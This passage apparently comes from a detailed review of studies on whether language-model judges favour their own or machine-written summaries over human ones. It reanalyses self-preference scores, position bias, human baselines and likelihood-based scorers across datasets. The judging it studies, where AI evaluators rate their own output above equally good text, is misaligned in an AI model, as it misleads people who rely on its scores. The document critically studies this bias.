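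The paper gives no error bars for these scores. In the checklist that the conference requires, the researchers say they weren't sure whether the usual significance tests apply. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with 1,000 articles the 95 percent interval extends at most about 0.03 on either side of the average. GPT-3.5's scores of 0.582 and 0.431 are both further than that from 0.5, so its preference did change direction between the two datasets.

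GPT-4's two scores are also far apart. If GPT-4 gave its own text a fixed bonus, the scores should be similar, unless the differences in quality were larger on CNN/DailyMail. That is possible, because GPT-4's high score and GPT-3.5's low score on CNN/DailyMail would fit a case where both models rated GPT-4's highlights as better. Neither score would then be a sign of bias.

The ranking of the models may not carry over to other tasks either. Panickssery and colleagues note that an earlier test on question answering found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and conclude that the question needs wider testing.

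### Verdicts that changed with the order

The researchers asked each model which summary it preferred and which it had written. Across both questions, the reversal rates were 25 percent for GPT-4, 58 percent for GPT-3.5 and 89 percent for Llama 2. For the preference question alone, the rates were about 16, 55 and 88 percent, averaged over the two datasets.

The count of plain verdicts shows the three models' behaviour on each dataset:

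| Judge model | Dataset | Chose its own in both orders | Chose the other in both orders | Verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 59.3% | 18.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 30.2% | 12.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 13.0% | 11.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 87.7% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 15.1% | 33.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0% | 0.1% | about 100% |

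On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 almost never chose the same summary after the order of the two was swapped, so its score of 0.505 is uninformative. GPT-4, by contrast, chose its own summary in both orders about 26 times as often as it chose the other summary in both orders.

Leaving out the reversed verdicts makes GPT-3.5 look much more biased on XSUM. It chose its own summary in 72 percent of its consistent verdicts, close to GPT-4's 77 percent, although its self-preference score was only 0.582. But those verdicts cover just 42 percent of the pairs. Position bias is strongest when two summaries are close in quality, so leaving out the reversed verdicts probably removes many of the pairs on which people would see no difference. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 chose its own summary in only 31 percent of its consistent verdicts.

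On these datasets, it makes little difference that the model's score comes from averaged probabilities while the human score comes from votes. The table allows a check, which is to turn the model's verdicts into votes and count each reversed verdict as half a vote for each side. GPT-4 then scores 0.707 on XSUM and 0.921 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with its published scores of 0.705 and 0.912. For the other two models, the two methods also agree to within about 0.02.

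### Grades given one at a time

For single scoring, the paper prints a separate result for each opponent. A score above 0.5 means that the judge model gave its own summaries higher grades than the opponent's. (The paper labels the CNN/DailyMail results as self-recognition, evidently by mistake.)

| Judge model | Opponent | XSUM | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.510 | 0.516 |
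| GPT-4 | Llama 2 | 0.534 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 2 | 0.514 | 0.518 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 0.496 | 0.492 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-4 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Llama 2 | Claude 2 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

Single scoring compresses differences, so the gaps are larger than they look. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 4 on the five-point scale, a score of 0.534 means it gave Llama 2's summary about 3.5, which is a noticeable gap. A score of 0.510 means it gave GPT-3.5's summary about 3.8.

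GPT-3.5 graded GPT-4's summaries slightly above its own and Llama 2's slightly below. GPT-4 ranked its own first, then GPT-3.5's, then Llama 2's. Both orders match the human ranking of the three models. Llama 2 gave all three models' summaries nearly the same grade.

GPT-4's higher scores don't necessarily mean that it favours itself more than GPT-3.5 does. The table implies that on XSUM, GPT-4 graded its own summaries about 1.146 times as high as Llama 2's and 1.041 times as high as GPT-3.5's. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that it graded GPT-3.5's summaries about 1.10 times as high as Llama 2's, or 0.524 on the table's scale. This is approximate, because averages of ratios don't combine exactly. GPT-3.5 gave itself only 0.503 against Llama 2, so GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 a bigger lead than GPT-3.5 gave itself, even though GPT-4 had written neither set of summaries. GPT-4 apparently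 spread its grades more widely in general, which would also widen the gap between its own summaries and everyone else's. On CNN/DailyMail the corresponding figures are 0.504 and 0.502, so the effect there is slight.

### The paper before and after its human test

Panickssery and colleagues published a first version of their paper in April 2024, before they had asked anyone to compare the summaries. They relied on the sums of two models' scores instead of human ratings, and said these sums showed self-preference "even in the absence of baseline human preference data".

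In the same version they distinguished self-preference from *disproportionate* self-preference, where a model prefers its own text even though it is no better than the alternative. They said their main hypothesis didn't require the disproportionate kind. That is reasonable. They hypothesised that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, and a model could do that even if its text was better. But it also means they designed the original experiment to answer a question about recognition, and the comparison with human opinion came later.

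Panickssery and colleagues added the human test in the version they published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The model scores are the same. The researchers removed the remark that the hypothesis doesn't need disproportionate self-preference, and they now say they are interested in models preferring outputs "of equal or worse quality". They still discuss controlling for quality under limitations and future work.

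Both versions define self-preference in two ways. In the abstract and introduction, the term applies only when people rate the texts as equal. The section on measurement drops this condition and defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by people or other models. The scores of 0.705 and 0.912 measure self-preference in this broader sense. A reader who combines the abstract's definition with these scores will conclude that GPT-4 chose its own summaries 70 to 90 percent of the time when people saw no difference, which the researchers never tested.

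*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which later repeated the summary experiments, criticises early tests for not comparing self-preference with the true quality of the texts. This criticism is fair for the first version, but the NeurIPS version includes a small comparison.

### What the 900 human judgments establish

The researchers took 50 articles from each dataset and paired up the three models' summaries of each article, which gave 100 pairs for every two models and 300 in all. They hired 20 annotators through the freelance site Upwork, all English speakers in the United States with bachelor's degrees in the humanities. Three annotators judged each pair, and each annotator judged 45 pairs for $60, an estimated $20 an hour. That allows four minutes per pair, enough to read a typical XSUM article and both summaries without rushing.

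The annotators read the article and answered "1" or "2", as the models did, and could not declare a tie. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57 percent of judgments. How precise that figure is depends on how much the three votes on a pair duplicate each other. The table gives the two extremes, one in which all 300 votes are independent and one in which three votes on the same pair count as only one:

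| Comparison | Human win rate | 95% interval, 300 independent votes | 95% interval, 100 independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | 57% | 51 to 63% | 47 to 67% |
| GPT-4 over Llama 2 | 63% | 58 to 68% | 54 to 72% |
| GPT-3.5 over Llama 2 | 58% | 52 to 64% | 48 to 68% |

The correct interval lies somewhere between those in the last two columns. For example, with a correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same pair, the interval for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 runs from about 50 to 64 percent. The preference for GPT-4 over Llama 2 is clear whatever correlation we assume. The other two preferences are probably real but could be close to zero.

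None of these comparisons shows equality, because all three win rates lie outside the range of 45 to 55 percent and would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Even if all the votes were independent, the margin needed to pass would be about 12 points for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 13 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 18 for GPT-4 and Llama 2. With an 18-point margin, a 68 to 32 split would count as no difference.

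Panickssery and colleagues conclude from this test that people rank GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and Llama 2 third, as benchmarks do, not that the three are equal. They describe the models' self-preference as "disproportionate to the actual quality differences". People see a small gap, but the models, GPT-4 in particular, judge the summaries as if it were large.

### Is the preference out of proportion?

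GPT-4's self-preference score averaged 0.81, while people preferred its summaries to the other two models' in 60 percent of judgments. The difference suggests an excess preference of 0.21, but part of that comes from comparisons with human-written summaries. GPT-4's score includes those comparisons, in which all three models showed their strongest self-preference, whereas the annotators compared only model-written summaries.

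The researchers show the paired scores for each opponent in a bar chart without printing the values, but the average still limits what they can be. Let $S$ be the tabulated score, $h$ the score against human-written summaries and $m$ the mean score against the two other models. If the average gives each of the three opponents equal weight, then

$$S = \frac{2m + h}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{3S - h}{2}$$

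No score can exceed 1, so $m$ is at least $(3S - 1)/2$. And since each model favoured itself most against human-written summaries, $m$ can't be larger than $S$. Averaged over the two datasets, this gives:

| Judge model | Possible score against the other two models | Human win rate against the same two | Possible excess preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
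| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.505 | −0.25 to 0.00 |
| Llama 2 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.395 | −0.13 to 0.11 |

GPT-4's score still exceeds the human figure after the correction. Even if it had preferred its own summary to the human-written one every time, it would have scored 0.71 against the other models, 11 points above the human figure of 60 percent. Sampling error in the human test doesn't remove the gap either. If all the judgments on one article counted as a single vote, the interval for the human figure would reach up to about 70 percent, just below GPT-4's lowest possible score of 0.71.

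The result depends on which opponents the average includes. Claude 2's summaries appear only in the single-scoring tables. If the paired averages included them as a fourth opponent, GPT-4's lowest possible score against GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 would be 0.62, and the excess could be close to zero.

People preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to the other two models' about half the time. GPT-3.5 preferred its own summaries no more often than people did and, if anything, less often.

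Llama 2's excess could be as high as 0.11, which is GPT-4's minimum, but this would not be evidence that it favours its own summaries, because position bias can also produce an excess. People liked Llama 2's summaries less than the others, so a fair judge's score would have been well below 0.5. Llama 2's position bias pushed its score up towards 0.5.

So the claim that models favour their own summaries disproportionately rests on GPT-4, and most of the evidence for it comes from one dataset. GPT-4's score against the other models must be at least 0.87 on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSUM it could be as low as 0.56, which is below the overall human figure of 0.60. The paper doesn't give human win rates for each dataset, but it is hard to believe that people preferred GPT-4's CNN/DailyMail summaries as strongly as GPT-4 did. Each dataset supplied half the pairs, so given the overall rate of 60 percent,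 a human rate of 87 percent on CNN/DailyMail would mean only 33 percent on XSUM, with people preferring the weaker models' summaries two to one. Even then, GPT-4's score on XSUM would be far above the human rate.

A better explanation in GPT-4's defence is that it judged more accurately than the annotators. If the annotators picked the better summary 70 percent of the time, a human win rate of 60 percent would mean that GPT-4's summaries were really better in 75 percent of pairs. An unbiased judge that made no mistakes would then score 0.75, which is within GPT-4's possible range. But GPT-4 would have to be much more reliable than people with humanities degrees who had four minutes per pair. This is possible, but readers can't check it because the paper doesn't report how often the three annotators of a pair agreed.

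The instructions also differed, in that only the annotators were told that a longer summary is not necessarily better. If GPT-4's summaries tended to be longer, this warning could have lowered their human win rate, while a model that prefers longer summaries would still have chosen them. The result would look like self-preference even if GPT-4 preferred long summaries regardless of who wrote them.

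Most of these doubts could be reduced with little work. GPT-4's summaries appear in 200 of the 300 pairs that the annotators judged, and GPT-4 could judge those 200 pairs with the annotators' instructions. Its score could then be compared with the human win rate on the same articles and against the same opponents, separately for each dataset. Agreement among the annotators would give some idea of how reliable the human win rate is.

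## Do models prefer machine summaries to human-written ones that people like as much?

The three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested all favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Those human-written alternatives were the reference summaries from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which readers rate poorly. A judge model should reject a poor summary whoever wrote it, so a test for bias towards machine text needs human-written summaries that people like as much as the machine's. Researchers had to commission such summaries.

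### What readers think of the reference summaries

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 articles from each dataset, including the references and the output of ten language models. Three workers judged each summary, marking whether it was faithful to the article and rating its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The models included several versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The smallest of these, Instruct Ada, has about 350 million parameters, and the largest is Instruct Davinci.

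| Summaries | Dataset | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | CNN/DailyMail | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Instruct Ada | CNN/DailyMail | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | CNN/DailyMail | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| References | XSUM | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Ada | XSUM | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Instruct Davinci | XSUM | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

On CNN/DailyMail, even the small Instruct Ada model beat the references on every criterion, probably because journalists wrote these references as separate bullet points, which read badly when joined together. One reference opens with an exclusive tote bag and mentions its maker, Hermes, only in the last sentence, as a brand that two celebrities like.

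Workers found only 37 percent of the XSUM references faithful, but the others may still be accurate. Each reference was originally the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the dataset removes it from the article. If the journalist stated a fact only in that sentence, it looks invented to anyone who reads the remaining text.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found a similar effect in news reports about research papers. When four automatic fact-checking methods could use only the paper, the human-written reports scored 0.69 and those of five recent models scored 0.72 to 0.75. When the methods could also search the web, the human reports' scores recovered, because much of what the writers had added was true background. A judge model that sees only the article cannot check such additions, so it will mark down summaries that contain them even if it has no bias towards machine text.

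### Summaries by freelance writers

To get stronger human summaries for comparison, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six freelance writers with experience of blog posts, product descriptions and similar work. The writers summarised 100 articles, half from each dataset, in about 50 words each, as if for a news newsletter. They earned $4 per article, for an estimated 12 to 15 minutes of work. Instruct Davinci exceeded every word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words and got about 50. In the final comparison, the freelance summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0, so length can't explain any preference.

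Crowd workers rated the freelance summaries far above the reference summaries and about as high as Instruct Davinci's. They rated the freelance summaries slightly more coherent than the model's (4.39 against 4.26) but slightly less relevant (4.26 against 4.40), and judged them faithful less often (0.93 against 0.98).

The two sets of summaries differ more in style than in ratings. About 92 percent of the words in the model's summaries also occur in the article, compared with 81 percent in the writers' summaries. Copied stretches averaged 12 words in the model's summaries and 2 in the writers'. In a sample of ten pairs that the researchers analysed by hand, the writers never copied a whole sentence, although nobody had told them not to.

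Six readers then compared the same 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary, and they could call a pair equally good. Overall, they preferred the freelance writers' summaries and the model's equally often. They judged the freelance summaries more informative 51.1 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the model's summaries are on par with the writers'.

This parity is an average over six readers whose agreement on overall preference was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). The same readers reached 0.32 when they judged which summary contained more facts, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers found that individual readers had stable preferences, some for the model's summaries and some for the writers'. One reader had also written summaries for the study and rarely copied from the articles, but preferred the model's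 summaries 57 percent of the time even though they copied heavily.

Six other readers could therefore have averaged above or below 50 percent. The 600 judgments are probably also too few to rule out a gap of 5 points, particularly because each reader made 100 of them. Still, this result is much closer to an even split in human preference than any that Panickssery and colleagues found between their models.

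### GPT-4's scores for the same pairs

These pairs allowed the most direct test of what a judge model does when people see no difference. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had developed a way to score text with GPT-4. Given the task and a criterion such as coherence, GPT-4 first writes a list of evaluation steps. It then reads the article and one summary and returns a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by sampling 20 answers.

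They divided the pairs into three groups: those where people preferred the freelance summary, those where people preferred the model's, and those that people rated equally good. GPT-4 gave the machine summaries the higher average score in all three groups:

| People's verdict on the pair | Summaries that GPT-4 scored higher on average |
|---|---|
| Human-written summary better | Machine |
| Machine summary better | Machine |
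| Equally good | Machine |

GPT-4's scores partly matched people's preferences. It scored the freelancers' summaries higher in the group where people preferred them than in the group where people preferred the machine's. But it never scored them above the machine's, even where people preferred them.

GPT-4's preference for the machine summaries was small. The paper shows the average scores only as bars, without printed values, on an axis that runs from 3.75 to 4, so no gap can be larger than a quarter of a point. On the scale that Panickssery and colleagues use for single scoring, that is at most 4 / (4 + 3.75), or 0.516, which is about as far as GPT-4 favoured its own summaries over GPT-3.5's. The excess preference can't be calculated from an average gap, because the gap doesn't show how often GPT-4 scored the machine summary higher. The same gap could come from a slight lead on every article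 or a large lead on a few.

The low agreement between readers weakens the most striking of the three results, that GPT-4 favoured the machine even where people favoured the writer. Suppose that the votes of any two readers on a pair have a correlation of about 0.07. The reliability of an average over $k$ readers is then

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r} = \frac{6 \times 0.07}{1 + 5 \times 0.07} \approx 0.31$$

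Less than a third of the variation in the average votes comes from the summaries themselves, and the rest depends on who read them. Many pairs in both the "human-written summary better" and "equally good" groups would move to another group if six new people read them.

The result for all 100 pairs together doesn't depend on this sorting. The readers as a whole had no preference, while GPT-4 leaned towards the machine summaries in every group and therefore overall.

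Liu, Iter and colleagues offer two possible reasons for GPT-4's preference. The first is that summaries of this quality are hard to judge, and they cite the alpha of 0.07 as evidence. This would explain why GPT-4 disagrees with people on particular pairs, but difficulty alone should move its scores in both directions, and they all moved in the same direction. The second is that GPT-4 may use the same criteria when it writes summaries and when it judges them, which would lead it to favour machine text.

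The small lean towards the machine summaries could also reflect their accuracy rather than favouritism. Crowd workers marked 98 percent of Instruct Davinci's summaries as faithful, compared with 93 percent of the freelance writers' summaries. A judge that checked each summary against the article could reasonably give the machine a slightly higher average, even if readers asked for an overall preference cared more about style. Because the lean is so small, a few factual errors by the writers might account for much of it.

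The experiment also doesn't strictly test self-preference, because GPT-4 judged summaries from an earlier OpenAI model. Liu, Iter and colleagues call that model GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), while Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues list it as Instruct Davinci v2. GPT-4 may favour text from its own model family, machine text from any source, or summaries that stay close to the article's wording. Separating these explanations would require judges from other developers.

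### Judges from other model families

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine judge models from six developers. They used three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 3 models, Phi-4-mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The eight with known sizes have between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Five of the nine also wrote summaries, so the other four had none of their own to judge.

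The researchers chose 286 articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and 276 from WikiSum whose human-written summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words. This gave 6,744 machine summaries and over 94,000 judgments. Each judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

The researchers wanted to know how the preference changes as the two texts become more similar. They measured similarity by averaging two ROUGE scores and two scores from BLEU, another word-overlap measure, which comes from machine translation. The average runs from 0 to 1, and ordinary machine summaries stayed below 0.55. To get pairs with higher scores, they had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible.

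Judges rarely chose the human summary, however many words it shared with the machine summary. Every judge except the smallest Gemma preferred machine summaries more strongly when the two texts had fewer words in common. As the overlap grew, more verdicts changed with the order in which the summaries were shown. Mistral, for instance, chose the machine summary in less than a quarter of pairs when the overlap was above 0.5. Judges also preferred summaries by weak models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma and Mistral showed much the same pattern when the 1-billion-parameter Gemma wrote the machine summaries, although one tended to pick the last summary shown and the other the first.

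Models' preference for their own text, or even for text from their own model family, is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect. Qwen3 8B, which wrote none of the summaries, also showed the pattern. The researchers suggest that machine summaries may share a stylistic feature that models respond to.

But they collected no human judgments, and the only human opponent was the reference summary that came with each article. The link with overlap doesn't make up for this. When two summaries share most of their words, a judge has little to choose between, so any preference will fade and position bias will take over. The curve would look the same if the judges were fair and the references were poor. Nor is it strange that judges prefer a 1-billion-parameter model to the CNN/DailyMail references, since the crowd workers in the 2023 study preferred a model about a third of that size. (The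 references in the 2026 study are about twice the usual length, so their quality may differ.)

The preference for machine text was weakest for the rephrased summaries, which come closest to a comparison with quality held equal because they keep most of the human summary's content and wording. The judges may have been reacting mainly to content in the other comparisons, or the rephrased summaries may have had too little machine wording to favour.

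### Abstracts with a human baseline

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from people as well as models. They took 100 scientific papers and had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo write a new abstract for each from the full text, at roughly the original length. Eight judge models saw the original abstract and a machine abstract, in both orders, and chose which paper to include in a literature review. The human-written abstracts are stronger competition than news highlights. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al*, part of a later exchange about the study, that researchers put substantial effort into their abstracts.

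Research assistants compared the same kinds of pairs without knowing who had written each abstract, and could say they had no preference. They chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the authors' 88 times, with 24 ties. Against GPT-3.5, the count was 114 to 100, with 35 ties.

The paper reports these results as 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for GPT-3.5, which is the number of votes for the machine divided by all votes. This treats every tie as a vote against the machine. The judge models' shares leave out unclear answers altogether, so comparing the two overstates the models' bias. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the human figures rise to 0.64 and 0.53:

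| Who chose | Share for GPT-4's abstracts | Share for GPT-3.5's abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| People, ties split | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.79 | 0.64 |

People saw little difference between GPT-3.5's abstracts and the human-written ones. They chose GPT-3.5's at a rate of 0.53, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.47 to 0.59 if all the judgments are independent. GPT-3.5 chose its own abstracts at almost exactly the same rate, while GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's abstracts at a rate 7 points higher than people did, and Mixtral 14 points higher. For GPT-4's abstracts, GPT-4 itself exceeded the human rate by 13 points, but the three models from other developers exceeded it by more. As with the small judges, the data fit a general preference for machine-written text better than self-preference.

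It is unclear how much of this preference is bias. Laurito and colleagues call their result for abstracts inconclusive because the models may write better abstracts than the papers' authors do. They also describe their human data as preliminary. The models and the human assistants answered slightly different questions, since the models chose a paper and the assistants chose the text they preferred.

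The published version, *AI–AI bias* (2025), also includes plot summaries from Wikipedia. It reports that models favoured the machine-written text more often than people did across all its materials, which include product descriptions. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that no text was labelled, so the preference may have little to do with recognising a machine author.

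### Do machine summaries match human ones today?

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that crowd workers clearly preferred human-written summaries to those of five 2026 models. This is unexpected, because the 2023 comparison found a tie and models have improved a great deal since then. The difference between the two results must therefore come from the material, the writers or the readers.

The 2026 study used much harder material than Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, who used single news articles. It covers Chinese novels, research papers rewritten for a general audience, groups of news articles about one event, recorded conference talks and European Union law. Length seems to matter especially. For the research papers, judge models rated human summaries more informative than machine ones by 0.18 points on the 5-point scale in the shortest third of documents and by 0.54 in the longest third.

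The human summaries were published with the datasets, so some of the models may have seen them in training. To avoid this, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new summaries without any AI tools. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. For the groups of news articles, which are closest to the material in the 2023 study, it rose from 0.38 to 0.44 on informativeness and from 0.32 to 0.38 on faithfulness. The models kept a lead of 0.08 on coherence, but a difference that small means little with 24 summaries per dataset. These writers had up to two hours per summary, while the freelancers had 15 minutes. The two studies may disagree partly because of how much work went into the human summaries.

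The readers differed too. The 2026 study gave 787 people a qualifying test and kept the 167 whose ratings followed those of five subject experts. The researchers also dropped anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the rest. The 2023 study screened its readers only on how they judged which summary contained more facts, and let them follow their own taste in the overall choice. Both results can be correct, since the human summaries won among people selected to rate as experts do and tied among people who were not.

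Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues instead attribute the parity in earlier studies to the use of a single overall vote, because readers can overlook missing content when the prose is fluent. That can't fully explain the parity, since readers in their own study also gave an overall ranking and clearly favoured the human summaries. But those readers also had to rate informativeness and faithfulness, which may have led them to give content more weight.

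The judge models in this study also preferred the human summaries when the researchers left out each model's marks for its own summaries. Including those marks shrank the human lead and, in a few cases, eliminated it. On coherence, human summaries went from 0.02 points ahead of GPT-5.4's to 0.13 behind. GPT-5.4 was only one of five judges, so to move the average by 0.15 points it must have scored its own summaries about 0.75 points higher, relative to the human ones, than the other four judges did. The same calculation for informativeness gives a difference of only 0.15 points.

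So current judge models can prefer human summaries by a wide margin when readers do, and a general preference for machine text evidently doesn't outweigh a large difference in content. Neither study compares current models with skilled writers on short summaries of single news articles, the task that Panickssery and colleagues used. For that task, the best evidence that models match human writers is still the 2023 tie between six freelance writers and a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

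## Does the pattern hold across scoring methods, languages and newer models?

GPT-4 favoured its own summaries when it compared summaries in pairs and, less strongly, when it graded them one at a time. An older scoring method also produces self-preference, almost by design. When asked directly about quality, some models favour their own text and others mark it down. Studies of the newest models rarely combine summaries with human ratings, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to these models.

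### Scoring a summary by its probability

A *likelihood-based* scorer rates a finished summary by measuring how likely a language model would have been to write it, without having the model generate a verdict. BARTScore introduced this method using the model BART, and T5Score and GPTScore use other models.

The model first reads the article. The scorer then goes through the summary one token at a time and reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It takes the logarithm of each probability and adds them up:

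$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, C)$$

Here $h_t$ is the $t$-th token in a summary of $m$ tokens, $h_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $C$ is the text the model read first. The weight $w_t$ is usually the same for every token. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose that after reading the article about the beach accident, a model gives the three words "A small plane" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 1, they score −1.43. If the words "Two sunbathers died" get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, they score −2.48. The second opening scores lower because the model gave its words lower probabilities, even though nothing in the article makes it a worse opening.

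Scoring like this favours a model's own text because the model used the same probabilities to write it. The model can therefore favour its own text without recognising it. If it always chose the most probable next token, any other summary scores lower at the first token where the two differ. The other summary can still score higher overall if its later tokens are easier to predict.

### Twenty scorers and their own summaries

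Liu, Moosavi and Lin tested for this pattern with 20 scorers built on BART, T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-2, GPT-3 and a model from Cohere. Models from the same families wrote summaries of 500 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 500 from XSUM. Some of these models had extra training on one of the two datasets, and others had none.

Scorers tended to give higher scores to summaries by the model they were built on, especially when the writer and the scorer had the same size and the same extra training. T5 scorers also favoured T5 models of other sizes. Shared training data sometimes mattered more than shared family. T5 scorers trained on XSUM gave higher scores to summaries by BART models trained on XSUM than to those by T5 models without extra training, even for CNN/DailyMail articles, probably because they favoured XSUM's one-sentence style.

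The bias was stronger when $C$ was the article than when it was the reference summary. This makes sense because a model writes its summary from the article, so scoring the summary from the article repeats the conditions that made those words likely. Liu, Moosavi and Lin find this worrying because researchers often check a summary's accuracy with scores that don't use a reference summary.

Length complicates the result. Most BART and GPT scorers gave higher scores to longer summaries, while T5 scorers and those trained on XSUM leaned towards shorter ones. BART models without extra training wrote some of the longest summaries, so a BART scorer could favour them for their length alone. (A plain sum would penalise length, since each extra token adds a negative number. With weights of $1/m$ the score becomes an average per token, and a long summary can do well if it copies predictable phrases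 from the article.)

The size of the bias is also hard to judge, because the researchers rescaled each scorer's results so that the lowest-scoring writer got 0 and the highest got 1. This makes scorers comparable but hides whether the original gap between those writers was tiny or huge.

The human ratings came from two existing sources, SummEval and RoSE. The most useful comparison is between BART and T5, because SummEval's experts rated them almost equally. BART scorers gave BART's summaries high scores. T5's summaries did better with T5 scorers, but only some versions of the T5 scorer ranked T5 above BART. When two scorers rank equally rated models in opposite orders, a difference in quality can't explain both rankings.

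But this evidence covers only one pair of models and 100 articles, and the researchers say the human data are too limited for firm conclusions. Many of the models in their main experiment don't appear in the human data. The scorers' ratings also matched human opinion poorly, with correlations with the experts' ratings ranging from −0.17 to 0.55 across SummEval's four qualities. A scorer's ratings could therefore easily differ from people's for reasons unrelated to who wrote the summary.

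### Summaries in English and Chinese

Developers now mostly ask a model for a grade instead of computing probabilities. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded their own summaries. The models summarised 150 documents, 25 each from news, government reports, medical literature, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. The researchers also had the documents translated into Chinese, and each model summarised both versions.

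Each judge scored summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and the researchers averaged the three. They define *self-evaluation bias* as the score that a model gives its own summaries minus the average score that the other judges give them. If $s_{j,m}$ is judge $j$'s average score for model $m$'s summaries, then with four judges

$$\text{bias}_m = s_{m,m} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq m} s_{j,m}$$

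Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. The researchers tested each difference for significance at the 5 percent level, separately for English and Chinese, but their discussion doesn't give the sizes of the differences. They conclude that a model can be biased for or against its own work.

Because every judge scores the same summaries, writing well does not raise a model's bias score. But the measure does not separate self-preference from leniency. If one judge gives every summary 0.90 and the other three give every summary 0.80, the lenient judge has a bias of +0.10 although it scores its own summaries no higher than the others. Claude may simply be a lenient judge and Llama a strict one. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to check how leniently each judge scores other models' summaries.

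The baseline also consists of other models' scores, although Min and colleagues had human annotations of the same summaries. Averaged over the three criteria, people's scores for Claude were 74 out of 100 in English and 70 in Chinese. Llama's were 68 and 59, the lowest of the four models in both languages. If the other models scored Llama's summaries too high, Llama's low scores for its own work may have been more accurate.

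The human annotations couldn't settle this completely, because the annotators worked with model output. When they checked whether a sentence was faithful to the document, they saw a provisional label and arguments for and against, all from Llama 3.1 70B, so their scores are not independent of that model. They also read the Chinese summaries in English translations by GPT-4o. Native Chinese speakers had checked the translations, but the scores still don't show how a Chinese reader would rate the Chinese text.

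All four judges agreed less closely with the human faithfulness labels in Chinese than in English, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.59 in Chinese and 0.55 to 0.67 in English. A difference in self-evaluation bias between the two languages could therefore come from weaker judging in Chinese rather than from self-preference.

### Separating quality, leniency and self-preference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings and leniency together. They fit a regression, an equation that predicts a judge's score from several factors at once:

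$$y = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j q + \gamma_j \mathbf{1}_{\text{own}} + \lambda_F \mathbf{1}_{\text{family}} + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

The judge's score for a text is $y$, and $q$ is the average human score for the same text. Each judge $j$ has its own leniency, $\delta_j$, and its own slope, $\beta_j$, which measures how strongly its scores follow the human ones. The term $\eta_d$ adjusts for criteria on which judges generally give higher scores than people do, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error term.

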